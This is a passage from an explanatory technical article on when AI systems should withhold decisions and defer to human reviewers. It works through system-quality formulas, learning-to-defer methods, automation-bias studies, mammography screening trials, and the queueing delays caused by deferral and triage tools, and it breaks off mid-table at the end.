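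Sargeant and colleagues are also unsure how either design fits the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits most decisions made solely by software, as long as the person affected receives information about the decision and can contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a human has "meaningful" involvement, a term the government has the power to define. A lender could therefore avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve flagged predictions without properly reviewing them. To make this harder, Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty for each case, whether it triggered a flag, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

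## What happens to the cases that are withheld

A lender that sends doubtful loan applications to its staff gains only if the staff judge those applications better than the software would have. Selective accuracy doesn't measure this, because it counts only the applications the software decides. The lender could raise it to 100% by letting the software decide the two easiest applications and giving the rest to staff who guess.

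### Counting every case

If F(t) is the share of withheld cases that the fallback decides correctly, then system quality is:

V(t) = φ(t) × SA(t) + (1 − φ(t)) × F(t)

Suppose the clinic's files fall into three equal bands of confidence. From the lowest band to the highest, the software is right on 60%, 80% and 95% of files, and clinicians are right on 70%, 72% and 90%.

| Bands sent to clinicians | Selective accuracy SA | System quality V |
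| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Lowest | 0.875 | 0.817 |
| Lowest two | 0.950 | 0.790 |
| All three | none | 0.773 |

Selective accuracy rises as more cases are withheld, as long as the software still decides some, but system quality peaks when only the lowest-confidence band goes to the clinicians. Sending them the middle band as well replaces software decisions that are right 80% of the time with clinician decisions that are right 72% of the time.

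The clinicians are slightly less accurate than the software overall, but the two together do better than either alone. Withholding two bands also does better than having no gate (0.790 versus 0.783), so a clinic that only compared its results with and without the gate would keep a threshold that is too strict.

Now suppose the clinicians are right on only 0.55 of cases in the lowest band. Withholding that band lowers V from 0.783 to 0.767, while selective accuracy still rises to 0.875. The software's record is the same in both clinics, so nobody can tell them apart without checking the clinicians' decisions.

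Some systems have no fallback, such as a search engine that returns nothing when its confidence is low. If an unanswered query counts as a failure, F is zero and V is the share of all queries that the system answers correctly. Abstaining cannot increase that share, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is worse than none.

### The rule for withholding

Raising the threshold slightly above t withholds the cases whose confidence is exactly t. As before, a(t) is the system's accuracy on them and g(t) is their density. If b(t) is the fallback's accuracy on them, then:

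dV/dt = g(t) × (b(t) − a(t))

So a system should withhold a case only if the fallback is right more often than the system at that level of confidence. The condition for selective accuracy compared a(t) with the system's accuracy above the threshold, but this condition compares a(t) with the fallback's accuracy. Withholding more cases can therefore lower V at every step even when the score has no inversion zones. Doku makes the same distinction, noting that the theorem's conditions do not concern how the model's errors relate to an expert's.

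The gate's gain over having no gate is the share of cases withheld times the difference between the fallback's accuracy and the system's accuracy on those cases. At a threshold of 0.4, Doku's software would have been right on about 26% of the hospital stays it withheld, so the gate would help if clinicians were right on only slightly more than that. However, the software derived the pathways itself, and it is unclear how often a clinician would choose the same one.

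A single threshold is the best policy only if the fallback is better below some level of confidence and worse above it. Suppose the clinicians' accuracy is 0.55, 0.90 and 0.90 in the lowest, middle and highest confidence bands. The best policy is to withhold only the middle band, which gives a V of 0.817. A confidence gate cannot withhold the middle band without also withholding the lowest, so the best it can achieve is 0.800, with both withheld.

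### When Chow's fixed price is right

Chow's rule, which rejects a case when the chance of a right answer is below 1 − d, is a special case of this comparison. Let e be the cost of one review, on a scale where an error costs 1. Withholding case x is worthwhile if the review and the reviewer's possible error together cost less than the system's possible error:

e + (1 − b(x)) < 1 − a(x)

This becomes Chow's rule if d = e + 1 − b(x). Chow's rule uses the same d for every case, so it is right when the fallback is equally accurate on all of them. The 90% threshold for the cheque-reading machine was based on a clerk who never makes a mistake. If the clerk misreads 5% of the rejected characters, d rises from 0.1 to 0.15 and the machine should accept readings that are at least 85% certain.

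Assigning the same value to every withheld case can mislead when the fallback's accuracy varies. In the second clinic above, the clinicians are right on 0.55, 0.72 and 0.90 of the files in the three bands, an average of 0.723. A manager who knows only the average, and treats reviews as free, will withhold every file on which the software's chance of being right is below 0.723. Those files make up the lowest band, where the clinicians do worse than the software.

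### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a system on a person's past answers as well as the right ones, so that it can model the person's errors along with its own. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the method in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it its standard training objective in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a classifier that chooses an answer and a rejector that decides whether to use that answer or ask the person. The system's wrong answers on cases it keeps and the person's wrong answers on cases it defers both count as errors.

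The best classifier gives the most probable answer. The best rejector defers whenever

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(most probable answer is right | x)

The rejector applies the rule from the previous sections to each case instead of each level of confidence. It can use everything in the file, so it could learn that a clinician is good with heart patients and poor with rare infections, even if the software is equally confident about both.

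An error count is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in the network usually leaves it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treated "defer" as one more answer next to the K real ones. The network assigns a probability q to each of the K + 1 options, and the loss for one training case is:

−log q(right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

For cases of a given kind, this loss is lowest when q(k) is P(k)/(1 + P(person right)) for each answer k, and q(defer) is P(person right)/(1 + P(person right)). The denominators are equal, so picking the option with the highest q applies the rule. Suppose three pathways have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the clinician is right on 70% of such files. The trained network should assign 0.35, 0.18 and 0.06 to the pathways and 0.41 to deferral, so it defers.

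The method needs past cases that have both a reliable right answer and the person's own answer, which few organisations collect. Later work has dealt with scarce data, badly calibrated estimates of the person's accuracy, and choosing among several people. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested choosing among several people on noisy photographs, using three simulated experts who were each reliable on four of the ten kinds of object. Its method sent photographs to better-suited experts than did a baseline that asked a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5.

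### Reviewers who get tired

The standard objective also assumes that the person's accuracy is constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a clinician is right on 80% of a certain kind of file at 9 a.m. and 70% at noon, software with a confidence of 0.75 should defer those files at 9 a.m. and decide them itself at noon.

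Mou and colleagues gave the rejector a memory, a recurrent network that takes in the sequence of cases and whether the person was right on the last deferred one. They tested it on photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert whose accuracy over a sequence of 50 images followed that of one of three real annotators.

| Accuracy of system and expert together | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
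| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| With memory | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| With memory, no feedback on the expert | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The system kept almost all the gain when it received no feedback, so the gain came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually declines. Feedback mattered more when accuracy dropped in a way that was absent from the training data.

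The simulated experts were unrealistic because they were equally accurate on easy and hard images, so Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had actually given. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. In a further test on chest X-rays, they exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the results are a poor guide to how much a hospital would gain.

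The system measures the person's accuracy only on deferred cases, so if it has stopped deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered.

### Are the system's hard cases easy for people?

People often justify deferral by saying that humans are good at what machines find difficult. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) builds a version of this assumption into its model, in which software estimates how harmful a post is from a few extracted features, while a human reviewer observes its true harmfulness. If the reviewer is always right, every deferral is worthwhile apart from the time it takes, which the next section covers.

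Human review is more useful for some posts than for others. Suppose one type of post is always slightly harmful. Its average harm is close to the borderline, but removing it is always right, so a reviewer adds nothing. Another type is very harmful on average, but three in ten of these posts are harmless, so a reviewer prevents many wrongful removals. Lykouris and Weng show that a rule that sends posts to reviewers when their average harm is borderline wastes time on the first type and misses the second.

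Reviewers have an advantage like this only if they have information that the software lacks. A doctor, for example, can examine a patient whose file contains little information. Sargeant and colleagues discuss loan defaults and reoffending, where the outcome is in the future and the official has no more access to it than the model does. They call the assumption that unaided judgment is better on uncertain cases "frequently unwarranted".

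Passing withheld cases to a reviewer helps more when the reviewer and the system make different mistakes. Suppose the software in the opening example can pass files to one of two reviewers, each right 80% of the time overall. The first is right on 80% of the files in every confidence band. The second struggles with the same files as the software, and is right on 62% of the lowest band, 82% of the middle band and 96% of the highest. Giving the lowest band to the first reviewer raises V from 0.783 to 0.850, while giving it to the second raises V only to 0.790.

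*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on withheld cases from wildlife photographs. Motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti take far more pictures than rangers can check, and most contain no animal. A model filtered out the empty ones and deferred about 1% of the pictures. It was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so its confidence was a good guide to which pictures it would get right. Volunteers had earlier labelled the whole collection with 96.1% accuracy, and a simulation using their labels predicted that deferral would be more accurate than either the volunteers or the model alone.

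The researchers then showed 80 deferred pictures, half of which the model had classified correctly, to 198 people recruited online. When these people did not see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures the model had got right and on 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. At the same rates, they would be right on about 60% of all the deferred pictures, barely more than the model's 57.7%.

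These reviewers were newcomers with a short training session, and experienced volunteers might have done better. But the pictures that were too hard for the model, such as those with a distant or half-hidden animal, were also too hard for the reviewers. The earlier volunteers' average accuracy of 96.1% would have been a very poor estimate of the reviewers' accuracy on the deferred pictures.

### Telling people that the system has abstained

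Simulations of deferral usually use answers that people gave without software and assume that they would answer the same way after a deferral. Bondi and colleagues tested this by changing the message that came with each picture.

| Message | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |
| The model's prediction alone | about 57% |

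The last two figures are calculated from averages they report. The notice alone helped, perhaps because people concentrated harder on a picture they expected to be difficult. Adding the prediction cancelled most of that benefit. People were more likely to follow a wrong prediction than to benefit from a right one, since they already agreed with most of the right ones. This is some evidence against the design Sargeant and colleagues prefer, which shows an uncertain prediction with a warning, although the participants were not loan officers or judges.

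A study of clinicians found that a notice that scores have been withheld can also change which errors people make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or a combination of these. Each clinician decided three cases alone and then six with software that scored each of the three conditions. The software showed all its scores to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced scores likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you".

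The table covers only the conditions for which the software's score was likely to do harm. False positives are unnecessary treatments, and false negatives are missed treatments.

| | Right decisions | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Software's score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Score withheld, with notice | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, especially when the screen showed scores for the other two conditions. Before starting, they had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not mean this. The false-negative rate was 13 percentage points higher than without the software among clinicians who had never used such software in practice, and 2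 points higher among those who had.

Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but the drop was not statistically significant, and tiredness may explain some of it because the unaided cases always came first. The rise in missed treatments was significant. In this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so V could understate the harm because it counts all errors equally.

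Jabbour and colleagues also used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. The software withheld every wrong score and a few right ones, so only about 11% of the withheld scores were right. The comparison between 62% and 55% is still a fair test of how clinicians react. But a real confidence gate would withhold many more right scores, and clinicians would have to outperform a far more accurate system on the withheld cases.

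### A pile with too much of one kind

The gate also determines the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) compared a plain confidence gate, a method that subtracts the person's estimated accuracy from the classifier's confidence, and a recent form of learning to defer. They used chest X-rays, with collapsed lungs in 3.2% of the training cases. When the system deferred about 10% of all X-rays, it deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung, depending on the method.

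To test how a skewed pile of cases affects reviewers, researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group got an even mix, one got 90% smooth galaxies, and one got 90% non-smooth. People recognised each kind least often when it made up most of their pile. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth, and 79% when 10% were.

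Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix of the two kinds of galaxy and 65–66% with the lopsided mixes. The statistical test found no overall difference between the groups, apparently because it gave both kinds equal weight. In practice, reviewers see mostly the common kind, so the loss of about ten points is the relevant figure for system quality.

This is the opposite of a well-known effect among airport screeners and radiologists, who tend to miss things that are rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants distrusted a long run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice test. When people in the lopsided groups switched answers after a long run, they were wrong more often than when they switched after a short one. Participants received no feedback on their answers and no warning about the mix. A warning might be enough to remove the effect.

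The experiment used amateurs and galaxies with fairly clear shapes, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a clinic. But the experiment suggests that F(t) can change with the threshold for a reason unrelated to difficulty. A clinic that measures its clinicians on an ordinary mix of files may get the wrong figure for the mix they will receive from the gate.

### Referring uncertain mammograms

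Much of the medical evidence on deferral comes from breast screening. In many programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a gate with two thresholds on past examinations from Germany. Software cleared examinations with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores, and referred the rest to a radiologist.

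The table gives results for two screening sites that supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either, as in the three-band example. The combination also correctly cleared 63% of the examinations without a radiologist. Other thresholds traded accuracy against the number of examinations cleared. One pair of thresholds cleared 73.8% and raised specificity to 95.9%, with no significant change in sensitivity.

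The simulation assumed that radiologists would make the same decision on each referred examination as a radiologist had made years earlier, without software, and that they would accept every confident result. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt the first assumption. The skewed mix of withheld cases was a smaller problem here, because cancers were about as common among the referred examinations as among all of them. The data included only cancers found by screening, so none of the three options could be penalized for cancers that both original readers had missed. Vara, which employed several of the researchers, paid for the study.

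Google DeepMind (2023) announced a similar result for CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a predictive model and when to defer to a clinician. On a large set of British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without increasing the rate of missed cancers. Google DeepMind described these tests as "hypothetical medical settings".

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Two large studies have since followed women through real screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on one of them, a randomised trial in Sweden called MASAI, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the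 AI group, software sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. They include the missed cancers that Leibig and colleagues could not count. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases and 93 cases. This met the trial's goal of showing that the AI arm was not worse. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

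PRAIM, the German study, is larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and used a later version of the software that Leibig and colleagues had tested. Radiologists chose whether to use it for each examination. The software marked 56.7% of examinations as normal, and it raised an alert when a radiologist had cleared an examination that it scored as highly suspicious.

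After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, but the adjustment matters because radiologists used the software more often on examinations it had marked as normal.

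Much of the gain probably came from cases where the software was confident. Radiologists accepted its alerts for 1,077 women, 204 of whom had cancer. These cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, although the second reader would have caught some of them anyway. The study does not report whether radiologists became better or worse at reading the examinations the software left unclassified.

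In both studies a radiologist read every examination, including those that the software considered safe, so neither tested a full confidence gate, in which the system decides its confident cases alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. The accuracy of AI reading alone varied so much between studies that the review advises every programme to measure it locally.

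Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations marked as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Of the 1,679 women with detected cancer in the AI group, 20 would have been missed because the software marked their examinations as normal. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. But cancer would be more common among those examinations, at about 14 cases per 1,000 instead of 6, and radiologists might read them differently.

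## Review queues and the cost of waiting

System quality, V(t), counts a withheld case the same whether a clinician decides it in ten minutes or in three weeks. For a stroke patient or a harmful post, a right decision that comes too late may be worth no more than a wrong one. The threshold partly determines the wait because it affects how many other cases the gate withholds.

### Why delay grows near full capacity

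Suppose the clinic's reviewers can clear 100 files a day, working around the clock, and the gate defers fewer than that. Queues still form because files arrive at irregular intervals and some take longer than others. When no files are waiting, the reviewers are idle, and they can't save that time for the next rush. As deferrals approach 100 a day, the reviewers have less spare time to clear a queue once it forms.

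The simplest queue model has a single server. Cases arrive at random at an average rate λ, and review times vary randomly (exponentially) around an average of 1/μ. The average time from deferral to decision is then:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

By Little's law, the average number of cases waiting or under review is λ × W. With μ at 100 files a day:

| Deferrals a day | Average time to a decision | Files waiting or under review | Delay added by one more file a day, over all files |
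| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 | 6 hours |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 9 | 27 hours |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 | 5 days |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 | no limit |

Looking at each case separately misses the effect in the last column. Raising deferrals from 95 to 96 a day lengthens the average time to 6 hours and the queue from 19 files to 24. Each day's patients wait a combined five days longer, and only six hours of that is the wait for the extra file.

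The benefit of a deferral doesn't grow as the queue gets longer. In the earlier three-band example, ten deferrals from the lowest band produced one more right decision. At 90 deferrals a day, the clinic gets nine more right decisions for nine days of total waiting, or one day of waiting per additional right decision. At 99 deferrals a day, each additional right decision takes ten days of waiting.

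Small changes in the threshold can make this difference. A clinic that receives 1,000 files a day defers 80 if it withholds decisions on 8% and 99 if it withholds them on 9.9%. Drift in the scores can have the same effect. In the ten-file clinic, drift increased the number of files to review from four to five. The same proportional increase would turn 80 deferrals a day into 100, and the queue would then grow without limit.

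A short trial may not reveal the problem. At 99 deferrals a day, a queue that starts empty takes many months to reach its long-run average length, and after two weeks it is only about a third of that length. Real review times vary less than the model assumes. If every review took the same time, the wait before review would be half as long, but it would still grow without limit as deferrals approached capacity.

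Some groups also wait longer than others. If withheld files take an average of 4.8 hours to reach a decision, the gate that withheld 60% of group B's files and 37.5% of group A's would delay patients by an average of 2.9 hours in group B and 1.8 hours in group A. This difference arises even if reviewers take files strictly in order of arrival.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

The obvious remedy is to defer less when the queue is long. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how much less. In their model, up to one question arrives in each round and a language model answers it. The system either accepts the answer or sends the question to a queue for experts. The cost of a round is:

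cost = c_hold × (questions in the queue) + c_exp × (1 if it defers) + c_e × (1 if it accepts a wrong answer)

The cost of keeping one question waiting for one round is c_hold, the cost of a review is c_exp, and the cost of a wrong answer is c_e. Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

If h is the accuracy of the language model's answers at a given confidence level, the policy with the lowest expected cost defers when

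c_e × (1 − h) > M(b)

where M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral with b questions already in the queue. It includes the price of the review and the expected increase in all later costs from having one more question in the queue. The system therefore defers when h is below 1 − M(b)/c_e. This is Chow's rule with a price of rejection that rises with the backlog.

The main experiments set c_e to 1, c_exp to 0.25 and c_hold to 0.03, and gave the experts a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. If no later question needed an expert, joining a queue of b questions would cost (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds of waiting, which gives these thresholds:

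| Questions in the queue | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if accuracy is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

On these figures, an answer with a 60% chance of being right goes to an expert if the queue is empty, and straight to the user if two questions are waiting. The true thresholds are lower, because sending a question to an expert also delays later questions that need review.

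The rule compares accuracies rather than raw scores, so it still works when the score has an inversion. With the smaller of the two main language models, the best policy sometimes deferred questions at one confidence level and accepted answers at a lower one, because answers at the lower level were more accurate.

Someone still has to choose the penalty for waiting, c_hold. In a test on artificial data, raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2 and the share of deferred questions from 50% to 23%. Accuracy, with deferred questions counted as right, fell from 91% to 81%. The model also applies the same penalty to every case, which wouldn't suit a clinic where some files are much more urgent than others.

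### Labels that come only from deferred cases

The rule depends on the accuracy at each confidence level, which the system has to learn from the experts' reviews. Nobody checks the answers the system accepts, so it gets feedback only on deferred questions, and only once their reviews are finished.

When only deferred answers are reviewed, a plain average of past reviews can stay wrong permanently. Suppose answers at some confidence level are right 60% of the time and the threshold is 69%, so the system should defer. If the first reviewed answer is right, the estimated accuracy is 100%. The system then accepts every later answer at that level and receives no more labels, so the estimate never changes. This has a 60% chance of happening at the first review. An estimate that is too low corrects itself, because the system keeps deferring and receiving labels.

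Saketos and colleagues replace the average with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy q that is still consistent with the reviews:

N × kl(average, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T

N is the number of finished reviews at that level, T is the total number of rounds, and kl is a standard measure of how poorly an accuracy of q explains the observed average. With 100,000 rounds, the right side is about 14, so a level needs 39 right answers with no errors before its estimate passes 0.69 and the system stops deferring. A less cautious variant replaces the right side with the logarithm of the ratio of questions at that level to questions reviewed, which is close to zero when experts have reviewed most of them.

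The system uses the same estimate to calculate M(b), so it accounts for the queue even when it defers in order to learn. An operator could also have people check a random sample of accepted answers, as the next section describes, but the model doesn't include this option.

### Results on three sets of questions

Saketos and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams). They used two small Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that matched the most common one.

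The table gives each method's regret over 100,000 questions, which is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for someone who already knows the accuracy at each level. A wrong answer counts as a loss of one unit. The "cautious" methods use the less pessimistic variant.

| Model and questions | Cautious, queue-aware | Cautious, ignoring the queue | Plain average, queue-aware | Score assumed calibrated, queue-aware | Fixed threshold |
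| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, GSM8K | 35 | 71 | 426 | 256 | 756 |
| 4B, NuminaMath | 108 | 4,985 | 1,057 | 232 | 542 |
| 4B, MedMCQA | 40 | 5,248 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,307 |
| 0.6B, GSM8K | 94 | 2,228 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,229 |
| 0.6B, NuminaMath | 159 | 21,540 | 1,264 | 529 | 8,414 |
| 0.6B, MedMCQA | 75 | 21,832 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 10,440 |

The largest figures come from simple overload. A method that ignores the queue defers whenever accuracy is below 0.75. On MedMCQA, the smaller model was right only 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, so this method tried to defer every question, but the experts could finish only about 35% of them. The queue stayed near its limit of eight, which adds a penalty of 0.24 per question. Few operators would leave such a system running, so this is a weak comparison.

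The fixed threshold is a better baseline. Saketos and colleagues chose it in advance to minimise the total cost, including waiting, on the assumption that the score was calibrated. The method in the preceding column makes the same assumption but adjusts its threshold as the backlog changes, and the fixed threshold had 2 to 16 times as much regret. Adjusting the threshold may not explain all of that gap, because the adaptive method also tracked how often each confidence level occurred, while the fixed threshold was chosen as if all levels were equally common.

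For the larger model, assuming calibration hurt results much more on MedMCQA than on the mathematics questions. Agreement among the 20 answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on MedMCQA, except that accuracy rose when all 20 agreed.

The plain average failed in the way described above. When Saketos and colleagues ran it 100 times on NuminaMath with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older and even smaller model, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending on luck in the early reviews. The runs that deferred less did worse.

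On MedMCQA with the larger model, over 50,000 questions, the cautious method that took account of the queue and the one that did not both had a regret of 42 when review was immediate, with experts finishing one review every round. When the experts had only a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round, regret was 36 with the queue taken into account and 8,605 without.

The paper's theorems apply to the more pessimistic version, whose regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds if no confidence level is too close to a threshold. On NuminaMath with the larger model, that version's caution led to a regret of 424, which was worse than simply assuming that the score was calibrated.

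### Posts that expire before anyone reviews them

In content moderation, a late review prevents little harm because most of the people who will see the post have already seen it. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. In their model, each post has a lifetime, after which nobody views it.

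Suppose one post arrives in each period, reviewers finish one every two periods on average, and a post's lifetime is 100 periods. If the platform sends every post to review, the queue grows by one post every two periods. From about the hundredth period on, each new post expires before reviewers reach it. Review then prevents almost no harm, and the platform does about as badly as if it had reviewed nothing. If it sent only about half the posts, reviewers could get to most of those in time.

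Lykouris and Weng describe the usual practice as setting two cutoffs on estimated harm and sending the posts in between to reviewers. Because the cutoffs are fixed, the queue overflows when many posts fall between them. When few do, reviewers are idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

Their rule sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the expected harm per period of leaving the software's decision in place, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets the balance between mistakes and delay. Lykouris and Weng set it to one over the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. When a reviewer becomes free, the next post comes from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

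Their main simulation has two types of post, mostly harmless and borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods, β × r × ℓ is about 1.3 for mostly harmless posts and 5.6 for borderline ones, so the rule lets at most two mostly harmless posts and six borderline ones wait at a time. When a burst of posts or a shortage of reviewers fills these places, the software's decisions stand until some become free.

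The simulation ran for 500,000 periods. In every 5,000, there were nine reviewers for the first 4,000 periods and two for the remaining 1,000. Lykouris and Weng compared their rule with five others:

- no reviews
- reviews of every post
- reviews of the mostly harmless type only
- reviews of the borderline type only
- a plan that matched the number of reviews to the known arrival rate and staffing, but not to the current queue

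Regret stayed close to zero under the queue-based rule at every lifetime from 50 to 500 periods. Under the other rules, regret was generally much higher and grew in proportion to the lifetime.

Two rules that looked sensible did badly in the simulation. The first was to review every borderline post. These posts arrived at 0.4 per period, and nine reviewers could handle 0.45, but during shortages two reviewers could handle only 0.1. The queue therefore gained about 300 posts during each shortage and lost only about 200 before the next one. The second rule, which planned reviews around known staffing, filled all the available capacity in every period. At 100% load, even small random variations make the queue grow without limit.

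Lykouris and Weng assume that the platform knows each post's lifetime. Their simulation uses only two types of post, and real platforms have far more.

### Posts that never get a label

Missing labels cause a different failure in this setting, because the system also chooses which waiting post a reviewer sees next. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which text posts are harmful half the time, videos are harmful 95% of the time, and the system starts with no data on videos. Text posts have a lifetime 96 times as long as videos, so the system lets many more of them wait.

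A standard approach, called optimism, is to estimate the benefit of a review at the high end of what the data allow, so that unfamiliar posts go to review. Here the optimistic rule queues videos for review, but reviewers take the next post from the longest queue, and the text queue is always longer, so almost certainly nobody ever reviews a video. The software's estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero, so it leaves them all on the platform.

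The solution was to reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would help the software decide whether to keep or remove similar posts, and to review that post first. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic rule reviewed no posts of the second type, while the rule with the reserved place soon identified them as harmful.

Saketos and colleagues tested a queue that handled questions in order of arrival, so a deferred question eventually got its label. If an operator ranks the queue instead, a deferred case may not be reviewed in time.

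### Moving some patients up moves others down

Radiology departments use ranked review queues. A triage tool marks scans that appear to show an urgent condition, and radiologists read those first. They still read every scan, so the tool changes only the order. This makes it possible to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of withholding decisions.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled how triage algorithms affect waiting times in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). In their basic case, one radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time, and 10% of patients have the condition. The algorithm flags 95% of patients with the condition and 11% of those without it. The radiologist interrupts the current scan when a flagged one arrives.

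Without the tool, the average wait is 40 minutes. With it, the formulas give:

| Patients | Average wait | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked by the tool | 2 minutes | 38 minutes shorter |
| Not marked | 49 minutes | 9 minutes longer |
| With the condition | 4 minutes | 36 minutes shorter |
| With the condition but missed by the tool | 49 minutes | 9 minutes longer |
| Without the condition | 44 minutes | 4 minutes longer |

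The average wait over all patients is still 40 minutes, because reordering the queue doesn't make the radiologist faster. Any time one patient saves is added to other patients' waits. The paper's summary plot shows a saving of 36 minutes at this load. Its text gives about an hour, which can't be right because patients waited only 40 minutes to begin with.

The tool saves only a few minutes in a quiet clinic with a load of 30%. Thompson and colleagues conclude that these tools help most in busy, short-staffed clinics. But patients the tool misses also lose the most time in those clinics. At a load of 95%, they wait about 235 minutes, compared with 190 without the tool.

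Thompson and colleagues use a published estimate that, for strokes caused by a blocked large artery, 3.9% of patients end up less disabled for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts. By that estimate, the 36 minutes saved would help about 9% of patients. If starting later harms patients at the same rate, the nine-minute delay would harm about 2% of those the tool misses.

### Several tools and an emergency that none of them covers

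The FDA had cleared more than 87 triage tools by late 2025, and some hospitals use several at once. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the model to this situation. Their main example has one radiologist, 30 minutes per scan, and patients with three urgent conditions:

- a blocked large artery in the brain, which one tool looks for
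- bleeding under the outer lining of the brain (subdural), which another tool looks for
- bleeding into the fluid around the brain (subarachnoid), which no tool looks for

The tools have the average accuracy of those that the FDA has cleared. Mastrianni and colleagues plot the changes in waiting time, and the formulas for one radiologist at a load of 80% give these averages:

| Condition | No tools | Both tools, equal priority | Both tools, blocked arteries first |
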